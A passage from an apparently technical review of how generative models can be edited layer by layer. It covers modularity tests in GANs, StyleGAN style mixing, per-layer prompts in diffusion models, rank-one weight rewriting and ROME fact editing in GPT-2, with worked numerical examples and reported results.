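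To test whether the groups are stable, Besserve and colleagues clustered two random subsets of the influence maps that shared a third of all the maps, and compared the labels on the shared third. With three groups, the two runs agreed on more than 90% of the channels. Agreement dropped considerably with four groups, and k-means, a more standard clustering method, did worse. This shows that the clustering is repeatable, but not that the groups are modular, because channels could fall into the same three groups every time and still be unable to vary independently.

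DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN with a similar architecture, and BEGAN (Berthelot, Schumm and Metz, 2017) is a later one that generates sharper faces. BigGAN generates images of objects from many classes.

| Model | Groups of channels | Layers swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β-VAE, faces | Background; face; hair | One |
| DCGAN, faces | Eyes, mouth and top of head; rest of face; sides of the picture, with hair and background | One |
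| BEGAN, tightly cropped faces | Hair; eye contours, mouth and nose; eyelids and face shape | Two |
| BigGAN, many kinds of object | Three groups without fixed names | Two |

The DCGAN groups don't correspond to natural parts of a portrait, yet the hybrids looked good. A convincing hybrid is therefore weak evidence that the model has separated the parts of a face the way a person would.

For BEGAN, Besserve and colleagues also measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance on 10,000 images of each type. They scaled the distances so that the one between real photographs and ordinary generated images was 1. Hybrids from the three groups were 1.02, 1.14 and 1.16 from the photographs, and between 0.04 and 0.10 from the ordinary generated images, so the swaps lowered quality only slightly. However, a swap that hardly changed the pictures would also score well. The measure also compares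 whole collections of images, so it doesn't show that any particular hybrid is one the model could have produced.

One could test faithfulness directly by searching for a latent code that reproduces the hybrid without an edit. Berthelot and colleagues had already done such a search for real photographs, adjusting the code until BEGAN's output matched each one as closely as possible. Besserve and colleagues don't report doing this for hybrids. In their 2018 abstract, they present their method as a way to uncover a modular structure, while in the version published in 2020 they more cautiously report modularity "to a certain degree".

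### Teddy bears and koalas

BigGAN takes a class label, such as "koala", along with the latent code, so channels can be swapped between images of different kinds of things. In hybrids of a cock and an ostrich, Besserve and colleagues could change the background while keeping a very similar bird in the foreground. One hybrid of a koala and a teddy bear showed a teddy bear in a tree. Another showed an animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour, in front of a wooden indoor background.

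Besserve and colleagues gave three of these hybrids, each roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings, to four image classifiers. All four labelled the first a koala, but they split evenly on each of the others. The classifiers evidently differed in how much weight they gave to the object and its background. Swaps in the layers nearest the output changed the pixels little, and the classifiers usually still recognised the original class.

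Some of these hybrids are probably unfaithful in the strict sense. The unedited model uses one class label at a time and may not be able to generate a koala-coloured teddy bear with either label. The example is interesting because it seems to go beyond the model's ordinary range, but Propositions 1 and 2 only cover edits that stay within that range.

### Why one layer was not always enough

In BEGAN, Besserve and colleagues got noticeable effects only when they swapped matching groups in both layer 5 and layer 6. In BigGAN, swapping groups in two successive layers within a block was more effective than swapping them in one. They say the greater number of layers most likely explains the BEGAN result, but they don't test this.

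To see what a second swap adds in a plain chain of layers, let u be the group's values in layer 5 and v the layer's other values, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the two images. Layer 6 computes its own group values A(u, v) and other values B(u, v).

| Layers swapped | Group at layer 6 | Other channels at layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | A(u₁, v₁) | B(u₁, v₁) |
| 5 only | A(u₂, v₁) | B(u₂, v₁) |
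| 6 only | A(u₂, v₂) | B(u₁, v₁) |
| 5 and 6 | A(u₂, v₂) | B(u₂, v₁) |

After a swap at layer 5 only, the first image still influences the group at layer 6 through v₁, and the second swap removes that influence. After a swap at layer 6 only, the other channels are still exactly those of the first image, and adding the layer 5 swap changes them too. If neither single swap works but the double swap does, both effects matter. The likely reason is that some of the information about a feature is in channels outside its group. This is plausible because the clustering assigns each channel to a single group even when the channel's influence map covers several regions.

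Depth alone probably isn't the explanation. The generators in the door study are also deep, and editing a single layer was enough to remove trees and add doors. But those edits were stronger, because they set channels to zero or to high values, while a swap only replaces one ordinary value with another.

BigGAN's architecture offers another candidate. This is an inference from the design, which no published experiment appears to have tested. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, describe BigGAN-deep, the version that Besserve and colleagues used. The entire latent code and the class label enter every block through normalisation steps, which rescale each channel to a standard mean and spread and then compute

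g(z, y) · r̂ + b(z, y)

where r̂ is the rescaled activation, y is the class, and g and b are a multiplier and an offset that depend on the code and the class. After a swap, the transplanted channels come from the second image, but g and b still come from the first.

As an invented example, suppose a channel from a koala image has r̂ = 2. In the koala run, with g = 1 and b = 0, the result is 2. In the teddy bear run, with g = 0.2 and b = −1, the result is −0.6, and a cut-off at zero then sets it to 0. The next layer could therefore undo a swap even if the group were a perfect module in its own layer. Swapping the next layer too would restore the koala's value there.

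BigGAN-deep also has skip connections around its blocks. They carry data from the first image past any swap made inside a block, which could weaken the swap. But they bypass both layers when two in the same block are swapped, so the repeated code and label, which act at every normalisation step, better explain why the second swap helps.

Image classifiers provide related evidence. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from trained networks. Removing any one layer from a plain 15-layer network reduced its performance to chance, while removing one from a 110-layer network with skip connections hardly changed its performance. A network of n blocks with a skip connection around each has 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them. However, the two networks also differ greatly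 in depth, and deleting a layer is not the same as swapping part of it, so the result only makes the explanation more plausible.

The case is weaker for BEGAN. Berthelot and colleagues describe optional skip connections that bring the first layer's activations back in after each enlargement of the grid, and Besserve and colleagues mention skip connections in the version they used. The model typically has two convolutional layers between enlargements. If layer 1 is the first convolutional layer, layers 5 and 6 are in the same pair, so the old activations would come in before both or after both and wouldn't explain why the second swap was necessary.

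One could test the idea in BigGAN by swapping a single layer and also giving all later layers the second image's latent code and class label. If the effect then appeared, that would show that the repeated inputs had suppressed it. Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN with and without the repeated latent code and found that repeating it improved performance by about 4%, so the two versions could in principle be compared. Both still receive the class label at every block, so this comparison would work best with two images of the same class.

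### The causal structure of the program and of the world

The causal model in this theory describes a computer program. The swaps directly test the claim that "these channels control the hair," which is about what happens when someone changes certain numbers in the program, not about why people have the hair they have.

In the church generator, the door channels and wall channels in layer 4 both depend on the latent code, and neither causes the other, whereas in the world people put up walls and leave openings in them so that they can get in. A generator that puts doors only on buildings has learned that doors and buildings occur together. It would have learned the same thing from the same photographs if the doors had come first and the buildings had formed around them.

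The face models support the same conclusion. The β-VAE and DCGAN learned different groups of channels from the same photographs, so at least one of the groupings does not match how faces vary in reality. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that DCGAN's grouping is further than the β-VAE's from the causal structure of the images.

Better training wouldn't necessarily solve this. Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, consider an ideal case in which the world produces pictures in two stages, the generator has two stages of the same form, and training fits the pictures perfectly. Let h be the first stage and f the second, and let ω be any invertible operation that the two stages can absorb. One can then replace h with ω⁻¹ ∘ h and f with f ∘ ω. The second stage undoes what the first stage added, so the pictures are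 identical:

f(ω(ω⁻¹(h(z)))) = f(h(z))

Editing the first stage can reveal a difference between the two versions that the pictures alone don't show. In the following invented example, each stage multiplies two numbers by its two weights, and both inputs are 1.

| | First stage | Second stage | Output | Output after exchanging the first stage's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True process | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 16 | 16, 4 |
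| Trained model | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 4, 16 | 8, 8 |

The model matches the world perfectly until someone edits it. After the edit, its prediction is wrong, even though nothing suppressed the edit and the second stage works exactly as before.

### How training moves a model away from the true process

The weights in the second row are also where ordinary training tends to end up. Take a single weight a in the first stage and b in the second, where training has to make ab equal to a target c. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights repeatedly, using a noisy sample of c each time. With step size λ and an error e = c − ab on the current sample, one step changes the difference of the squares as follows:

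a² − b² becomes (a² − b²)(1 − 4λ²e²)

For small steps the last factor is at most 1, and noise in the samples keeps e from settling at zero. The difference keeps shrinking until a and b are about equal, long after the fit has stopped improving. If the procedure updates a first and then uses the new a to update b, the weights drift somewhere else. How the work is divided between layers can therefore depend on a detail of the training software.

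Besserve and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowledge of the true process. If the two stages are independent mechanisms, an arbitrary edit to the first should leave certain overall properties of the output unchanged on average. One such property in the example is the mean square of the output. For the true process, the mean square is 136 both before and after the exchange, so the ratio of the original value to the average of the two values is 1. For the trained model, it is 136 before and 64 after, so the ratio is 136/100 = 1.36. A ratio far from 1 is a sign that the weights in one stage are tuned to those in the other. Besserve, Sun and Schölkopf (2018) had already reported that penalizing such deviations during training can increase modularity.

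The 2020 paper then tests edits on a face VAE by stretching every channel in one hidden layer horizontally by a factor of 1.5. At an intermediate layer, the eyes moved further apart but mostly kept their size. Stretching the finished picture would have widened the eyes too, so the later layers evidently drew normal eyes at the new positions. At a later layer with fewer channels, the same edit caused slight vertical artifacts, which got worse after 40,000 more training steps, though the penalty limited how much.

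This agrees with the theory, but the evidence consists of sample pictures and the pixel difference from a stretched output image. The pixel difference is an imperfect measure, because a good result with normal eyes also differs from a stretched picture. The theory assumes that the world works in the same two stages as the generator, and there is little reason to think this is true of real faces.

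Another experiment deliberately went outside the model's usual range by giving the generated people fluorescent hair, which is very rare in CelebA. Besserve and colleagues used their earlier clustering method to find the hair channels in the last hidden layer, then reversed the sign of the weights that turn those channels into colour. The hair turned pink but the haircut stayed the same. Rearranging the colours as well made the hair green or blue. No layer follows the edited weights, so the network could not suppress or reshape the change.

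People can instead supply the causal structure themselves. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) notes that flexible generative models make it impossible in general to identify the true counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) assumes that a picture consists of a shape, a texture and a background. It adapts BigGAN into a separate generator for each, because the original BigGAN learned everything as one function and can't draw a texture or a background alone. A fixed rule then puts the texture inside the shape and the background around it.

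Changing the background in such a system can't alter the object's shape, because the designers left no connection between them. The designers are assuming, however, that this division is right for a given kind of picture. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of the field, also describes the approach as computationally demanding and hard to generalise.

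## Image generators that take a control input at every layer

The church generator receives its latent code only at the first layer. StyleGAN, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2018, receives it at every layer, so an editor can change the code at one layer without changing it at the others.

### How the code enters

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, first convert the latent code z into a second code w, which has 512 numbers. The generator starts from a constant, and each layer then computes

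yᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁, w)

where yᵢ stands for the layer's activations. The version that draws faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 18 such layers, two for each grid size from 4 by 4 upwards.

Inside a layer, w determines two numbers per channel, a scale s and an offset b, together called a style. After each convolution, the layer normalises every channel and applies the style:

new x = s · (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + b

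The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the channel's whole grid. BigGAN, a simpler relative, uses z itself in these steps. According to Brock and colleagues, its original version gives each grid size its own piece of z.

If someone changes w to w′ at layer i only, that layer computes Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁, w′) and passes its altered output to layer i + 1, which still receives the original w. The change therefore reaches later layers only through the activations, which no longer match the w those layers receive.

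If StyleGAN's code is replaced with a second image's code at every layer up to i, layer i ends up with exactly the activations it has in the second image's run, provided that the random noise added at each layer stays the same. This edit is therefore equivalent to patching the whole of layer i with activations from that run.

### A later setting that overrides an earlier one

In an invented example, one channel records redness at four spots, two on a wall and two on a door. After normalisation in layer 5, its values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Layer 6 passes the channel on unchanged, normalises it again, and applies its own style with s = 1 and b = 3.

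| Edit at layer 5 | Output of layer 5 | Normalised in layer 6 | Output of layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (s = 1, b = 0) | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 4, 4 |
| Redder (s = 1, b = 5) | 4, 4, 6, 6 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 4, 4 |
| Redder, more contrast (s = 3, b = 5) | 2, 2, 8, 8 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 4, 4 |
| Activations overwritten | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4, 4, 2, 2 |

Layer 6 sets the overall redness and contrast no matter what style layer 5 used. The overwritten activations still affect the image, because normalisation removes a channel's mean and spread but keeps its pattern.

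A style can still have lasting effects, since real convolutions mix channels. Suppose the first channel has the values −1, −1, 1, 1, a second has −1, 1, −1, 1, and the next layer adds the two. The sum is −2, 0, 0, 2. If the style scales the first channel by 3, the sum becomes −4, −2, 2, 4. The two middle values were equal and now differ, and normalisation can't undo that. Karras and colleagues accordingly say that a style changes the relative importance of channels for one convolution, until the next normalisation overrides it.

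StyleGAN's images often contain blobs that look like water droplets. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, trace them to the normalisation behind this override. They hypothesise that a huge spike at one spot dominates the channel's mean and spread, so the size of the spike determines how strong everything else in the channel is after normalisation. The generator had apparently learned to use the spike to get information about signal strength past the normalisation. When they removed the normalisation, the droplets disappeared.

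Removing the normalization step would also have improved image quality slightly, but it would have removed separate control at each scale. A style can amplify a channel tenfold or more, and unless this is counteracted, later layers that are given a different code can't process the result properly. StyleGAN2, the model in the 2019 paper, therefore rescales the convolution weights to cancel the amplification expected from the style, without measuring each image's activations.

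### Storing a photograph in a middle layer

The difference between codes and activations matters when people edit real photographs with StyleGAN. They first have to find numbers inside the model that reproduce the photograph. Using a separate code for each layer loses fine details but makes the photograph easy to edit. Storing the activations of some layer k, plus the codes for the layers after it, reproduces the photograph almost perfectly but makes it hard to edit.

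Changing the code at layers 1 to k does nothing because, in the formula, the picture now depends only on the stored activations and the later codes. *Feature-Style Encoder for Style-Based GAN Inversion* (2022) notes that an edit that relies on the early codes requires changing the stored activations too. *Spatially-Adaptive Multilayer Selection for GAN Inversion and Editing* (2022) applies the edited code only after the stored layer, because the stored activations would not be compatible with an edited code at earlier layers.

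Bobkov, Titov and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Details*, report that if the stored activations are left unchanged, artefacts may appear or the edit may not work at all. They trained a separate network to adjust the stored activations. It takes the difference between the activations that the original and edited codes would produce at layer k, and predicts the adjusted activations. Herdt and Maass warn about the opposite problem, in which codes entering after the edited layer change what painted activations look like. This problem also applies to network bending, where artists transform StyleGAN2's activations directly.

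### Layout, objects and colours in generated rooms

To see what each depth controls, Karras and colleagues gave the four coarsest layers the code of one face, B, and the other 14 layers the code of another, A. The result had B's pose, face shape, general hair style and glasses, but A's colours. This is equivalent to patching B's activations into A's run, so B's pose carried over through 14 layers that all received A's code. Unlike the door edit, the patch left nothing of the original image in the edited layer. Giving B's code only to the layers with 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 grids transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and giving it only to the finest layers transferred mainly the colour scheme.

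Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, quantified such comparisons for scenes. Their main model is a 14-layer StyleGAN trained on images of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. They generated 500,000 images and used existing classifiers to score each one for concepts such as "indoor lighting". For each concept, they took the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring images and fitted a flat boundary between the codes that produced the two sets. Moving a code along n, the direction perpendicular to this boundary, should then add the concept to the image.

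A boundary alone proves little. In a bedroom model, even the least accurate one, for "railroad", sorted codes correctly 72.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore moved the codes of 1,000 new images along n and scored the pictures again:

Δs = average of max( F(G(z + λn)) − F(G(z)), 0 )

Here G is the generator, F is the classifier's score, n has length 1, and the step λ is 2. If the score rises by 0.2 in one picture and falls by 0.1 in another, Δs is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. Because decreases count as zero, random fluctuations in the classifier also push Δs above zero, so Δs is more useful for comparing layers than as an absolute measure. In the layer-by-layer analysis, only the style of the layers in question was moved.

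Edits changed layout most at layers 0 and 1, objects at layers 2 to 5, attributes such as lighting at layers 6 to 11, and colour scheme at layers 12 and 13. Yang and colleagues also asked 20 people to choose the best layers for each kind of edit. The published percentages for attributes add up to only 95.

| Layers chosen | For layout | For objects | For attributes | For colour scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
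| 0–1 | 95% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2–5 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 6–11 | 0% | 0% | 85% | 25% |
| 12–13 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 75% |

The effect of an edit direction depends on which layers receive it. Yang and colleagues moved the styles of layers 0 and 1 along the directions for layout, objects, lighting and colour in turn, and each time only the layout changed. Applying the direction for more indoor lighting at all layers changed both the lighting and the furniture, while applying it at layers 6 to 11 changed only the lighting.

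Edits to the object layers could turn a living room into a bedroom with the same layout. The sofa became a bed and pillows, while a lamp at the edge of the picture stayed where it was.

### Edits restricted to a range of layers

Yang and colleagues needed classifiers to find their directions. Härkönen and colleagues instead sampled a million codes and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which w varies most. A person then tries each direction on different ranges of layers and names the useful ones.

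Applying an edit to only some layers often separates effects that otherwise occur together. One component for faces changes both head rotation and apparent gender when applied to all layers, but mostly rotation when applied only to layers 0 to 2. Another changes age, hair style and lighting, but only lighting when limited to layers 5 to 17.

Some side effects remain despite the restriction. Making a car sportier also puts it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opens its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suspect that such pairings come from the training photographs. They also found that the direction for wrinkles ages adults but hardly affects children, and that the one for lipstick has little or no effect on male faces. As with the missing door, it's unclear from the output whether later layers suppress these changes or the edit supplies only part of what a wrinkled or made-up face requires.

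### Changing a single style number

An edit to w at one layer still changes the scales of many channels. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) instead change one scale at a time in StyleGAN2. The face model has 9,088 scales, and 3,040 of them belong to the small layers that convert activations into colours. These 3,040 scales affect colour across the picture without changing shapes.

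For the other 6,048, Wu and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in the number, and compared the most responsive area with the labels of a segmentation network. They counted a number as local if its area matched the same kind of region in most of 1,000 images. In the face model, 1,871 numbers (31%) were local, compared with 15% in a car model and 8% in a bedroom model. A style number scales a channel over the whole grid, so its effect is presumably local only when the channel is active mainly in one region, like the tree channels in the church generator.

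Wu and colleagues then looked for numbers that control particular facial attributes, and found at least one for 16 of 26 attributes, including smiling, grey hair and glasses. The other ten, such as "young" and "high cheekbones", tend to occur with other attributes in the training photographs. High cheekbones, for example, go with smiling, and the "young" attribute involves wrinkles, glasses and hair colour, each of which has its own control.

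To measure side effects, Wu and colleagues edited each image until a classifier's raw score for the target attribute had changed by a set amount, then averaged the changes in the scores for all other attributes. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing a single number caused smaller side effects than using GANSpace or InterFaceGAN, an earlier method that learns directions in w from labelled images. For instance, GANSpace's lipstick edit also lightened the face. The classifiers were trained on photographs in which lipstick and gender are correlated, so a lipstick classifier may miss lipstick on a man. Wu and colleagues used changes in the score to reduce this problem, but doing so doesn't eliminate it.

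Single controls can also have side effects. The earring control is entangled with gender, and an edit to one scale still passes through every later layer.

### Whether the layers are stages

Yang and colleagues compare the order of the layers to the way an artist chooses a perspective, adds furniture, and then decorates. Part of this order follows from the grid sizes. There are two layers for each grid size. Layers 0 and 1 work on a 4 by 4 grid, which is too coarse for details. The last two layers work on a 256 by 256 grid, where each position receives information only from its immediate surroundings, so they can recolour a bed but not move it across the room. The four groups of layers that Yang and colleagues found begin and end where the grid size changes.

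Training also contributes to the separation between layers. Karras and colleagues used two codes for up to 90% of the images StyleGAN produced during training, switching from one to the other at a random layer, so that the network could not rely on neighbouring layers having the same code. They then tested image quality with several codes per image. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better.

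| Training images with two codes | One code in the test | Two codes | Four codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.42 | 8.22 | 17.41 |
| 90% | 4.40 | 5.11 | 9.03 |

The two networks produce equally good images when each image uses one code. Image quality differs only when someone edits individual layers, which means much of StyleGAN's tolerance for such edits comes from training on them.

But layers also specialise to some extent in models that weren't trained on mixed codes. When Härkönen and colleagues gave different codes to the layers of one such model, BigGAN, changes to early layers affected the whole picture and changes to late layers affected mainly colour and texture. They judged the controls "more entangled" than StyleGAN's. Yang and colleagues likewise found that BigGAN's scene attributes respond best to changes in the upper half of its layers. The Progressive GANs in the door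 study receive their code only once, but they too have object channels in the middle layers and channels for colours and materials near the end.

Another possible explanation is progressive training, which starts with small images and adds layers for larger ones. *Editing in Style* (2020) says this encourages each layer to model variation at its own resolution. It can't be necessary, because Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN without it. StyleGAN2 doesn't add layers during training either, although its training still focuses on coarse content first.

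It is therefore reasonable to say that these generators work from coarse to fine, but much less reasonable to say that each layer has its own job. The single-number controls for glasses are on the 8 by 8 grid, those for smiling are on the 16 by 16 grid, and those for lipstick are on the 128 by 128 grid, as one would expect if the generator worked in stages. But Wu and colleagues found eight controls for bangs, spread over grids from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32. Clean control at one layer shows where an outside setting has its effect, and StyleGAN's designers worked to keep that effect from spreading.

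### Per-layer control in diffusion models

Most image generators are now diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many passes through one network. They have no counterpart to w that summarises the whole image, but many feed the text prompt into the network at every block, so one can ask whether layers differ in how they use it.

In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) gave different prompts to different layers of Stable Diffusion, whose network takes in the prompt at 16 layers. The network shrinks its grid from 64 by 64 to 8 by 8 and then enlarges it again. When the coarse layers, where the grid is small, received "green lizard" and the fine layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. Swapping the prompts produced a green cube.

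A second version of the test used 64 pairs of prompts and switched layers from the first prompt to the second in order from coarse to fine. The model CLIP scored how well the pictures matched the words. The object changed once the coarse layers had the new prompt, but the colour changed fully only when all the layers had it. Stable Diffusion normally receives a single prompt, so this division did not come from training on mixed prompts. The division also matches the layers' grid size better than their depth, because the network's first layers are fine and the coarse layers that determine the object are in the middle.

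Newer diffusion models often use transformers, which typically keep the same grid throughout. If layout still comes before texture in them, a changing grid can't be the whole explanation. *StitchEdit* (2026) describes this layout-first order as a consistent finding of earlier work and uses it to decide which layers to train. *Semantic Granularity Navigation in Image Editing* (2026) describes Stable Flow, which identifies "vital layers" in such a model and injects information from the source image only there. In both cases the editor has to test which layers to use, because these models don't have separate controls built in as StyleGAN does.

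## Rewriting the weights of a single layer

Most of the edits described so far affect one picture at a time. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues instead change the weights of one layer, so that every picture the model makes afterwards follows a new rule. For example, they pasted a hat onto one generated horse, and the edited model then put hats on horses in many poses, although its training photographs contained no horses with hats.

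### A layer as an associative memory

An associative memory returns a stored value when given the matching key. In a convolutional layer, the key k is the list of activations at one position of the layer's input, and the value v is the pattern that the layer adds to its output around that position. For a layer that turns 512 channels into 256 with 3 by 3 filters, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304. If the layer's weights are arranged as one matrix W, the usual convolution is the same as computing v = Wk at every position and adding the patterns where they overlap.

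In a trained generator, one key tends to match similar places in many pictures, such as the tops of towers, so giving that key a new value should change all of those places. It is hard to do this without also changing the values of other keys. If all keys were at right angles to each other, an edit could change the value of one without affecting the rest, but 512 channels allow only 512 such keys, and the layer has to handle many more contexts than that.

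Bau and colleagues therefore look for weights that store the new pair exactly and disturb the other pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖V − WK‖² subject to Wk* = v*

The columns of K and V are the existing keys and values, k* is the key to change, and v* is its new value. If the original weights W₀ already minimise the error without the constraint, the solution is

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k* and Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (dᵀk*)

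Here C = KKᵀ records which channels tend to be active together. The change Λdᵀ has rank one, meaning its rows are all multiples of d. The value of any other key k changes by Λ(dᵀk), so d determines which contexts the edit affects and Λ determines how it changes their values.

In an invented example, each key has two numbers and each value has one. The layer's sample contains nine walls with the key (1, 0) and one dome with the key (1, 1), and the original weights are (2, 1). The edit should raise the dome's value from 3 to 7. For this sample, C = [[10, 1], [1, 1]], so d = C⁻¹k* = (0, 1) and Λ = 4. The new weights are therefore (2, 5).

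| Weights | Wall (1, 0) | Dome (1, 1) | Turret (1, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Changed along k* itself: (4, 3) | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Changed along C⁻¹k*: (2, 5) | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

Changing the weights along either k* or C⁻¹k* gives the dome its new value, but the change along k* also doubles the wall's value. Multiplying by C⁻¹ removes the part of the dome's key that walls share. The turret, which is too rare to affect C, gets half of the dome's change. This is useful if the new rule should also apply to turrets; otherwise it is a side effect.

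Real layers also normalise their activations and set negative values to zero, so the formula for Λ doesn't apply exactly. Bau and colleagues still take d from the formula, but they find Λ by gradient descent. Some of their edits use several directions instead of one.

### Copy, paste and context

Their program lets the user make an edit without seeing this mathematics. The user first highlights an object in one generated picture, and the layer's output there becomes the new value. The user then pastes the object into a second picture, and the layer's input at that place becomes the key. Finally, the user marks similar places in a few more pictures, such as the heads of other horses, and the program computes d from the keys at those places. The update takes about eight seconds on one graphics card.

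To evaluate the method, Bau and colleagues made three edits to StyleGAN2 models and generated 10,000 images for each. They counted smiling faces with a classifier and used a segmentation network to measure how much of the dome area had become spire or tree. To measure side effects, they used LPIPS, a score of visual difference that is 0 for identical pictures, to compare the rest of each picture before and after the edit.

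| Weights changed | Smiling faces (side effects) | Domes to spires (side effects) | Domes to trees (side effects) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.4% | – | – |
| One layer, restricted directions | 84.4% (0.04) | 92.0% (0.02) | 48.7% (0.03) |
| One layer, any direction | 90.9% (0.30) | 80.7% (0.29) | 41.3% (0.45) |
| All layers | 85.8% (0.40) | 41.2% (0.36) | 10.2% (0.31) |

Restricting the directions reduced side effects at least sevenfold compared with changing the same layer freely. It also made the dome edits more effective, though it produced fewer smiles. Human judges preferred the unedited face to the edited one 50.9% of the time, which is close to chance, but preferred the unedited church to the one with spires 63.8% of the time.

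A weight edit can also remove something the model has learned to draw. The church model had learned to reproduce the watermarks of stock photographs, and 1,000 of its images contained 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 channels most closely tied to the text removed all the middle ones but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 channels left four and began to distort the churches. A rank-one update removed all the watermarks with little other change. Its target value came from a picture in which zeroing 30 channels had worked, but the update also worked on pictures in which zeroing them had failed.

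The last experiment reversed a relationship between distant parts of a picture. A Progressive GAN trained on kitchens draws reflections on shiny tables when someone adds windows to the wall. Bau and colleagues made 15 pairs of pictures with and without windows and swapped the bright and dim reflections in the target values. After a rank-one change to layer 6, adding windows made the reflections dimmer. Bau and colleagues show examples but don't give a success rate.

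### Why a copied value carries over

A copied value sets every channel of a small pattern to numbers from an ordinary run, as the activation vectors that Herdt and Maass pasted did. It therefore avoids mixing door and sky channels, which probably kept the door from appearing, and only its surroundings are new.

The difference between the spire and tree results suggests that surroundings still matter, since a tree growing out of a church roof is unusual, unlike a spire. But the spire edit used ten directions and the tree edit only one, which could also explain the difference. The segmentation network may also be worse at recognising trees in such an odd place.

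### Choosing a layer with cropped activations

The memory view requires a value to have roughly the same effect wherever the layer writes it. If a pattern produced a spire only in combination with its neighbours, copying it elsewhere would not reliably produce a spire. Bau and colleagues checked this with the isolated patches described in the missing door example. A lower Fréchet Inception Distance between pictures rendered from these patches and crops from complete pictures indicates that the patches depend less on their neighbours.

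By this measure, the best layers for editing are 6 to 11 in StyleGAN2 and 4 onwards in Progressive GAN. These numbers refer to stacks of activations. StyleGAN2's first stack is a constant, so convolution n outputs stack n + 1. The dome edits changed convolution 7 and the smile edit changed convolution 9, whose outputs, stacks 8 and 10, are both in the best range.

A low distance does not make a layer suitable for every edit. The test checks whether values are portable, but an edit also needs keys that pick out the right contexts. The last layers of a Progressive GAN also pass the test, but their channels mostly match edges and colours, so a key there might not distinguish a dome from any other curved edge. For the kitchen reflections, Bau and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one where a rank-one change fitted the targets best.

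### Editing facts in language models

The same approach works on other kinds of networks. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies it to image classifiers, for example to make one treat wooden wheels as ordinary wheels. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses it to edit facts in language models, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

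They first looked for where the model recalls such a fact, using a form of patching called causal tracing, which takes three runs. The first is an ordinary run on "The Space Needle is in downtown". The second adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The third uses the same noise but restores the first run's activations at one layer and one word, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

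In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last word-piece of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, the small networks that process each position separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

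Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second weight matrix of one such MLP with the formula above. The key is the activation that feeds this matrix at the end of the subject's name, averaged over texts with different openings. There is no picture to copy the value from, so ROME uses gradient descent to find a value vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris" instead of "Seattle", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The search does not require this vector to resemble what the layer outputs for a building that really is in Paris.

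Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, which they built for this purpose. The table shows how often the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer for the edited sentence and its paraphrases, and how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

| Method | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
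| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it had before the edit. Edits worked best at the end of the subject's name and in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had correctly identified where and how the model stores facts.

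### Where a fact seems to sit and where to edit it

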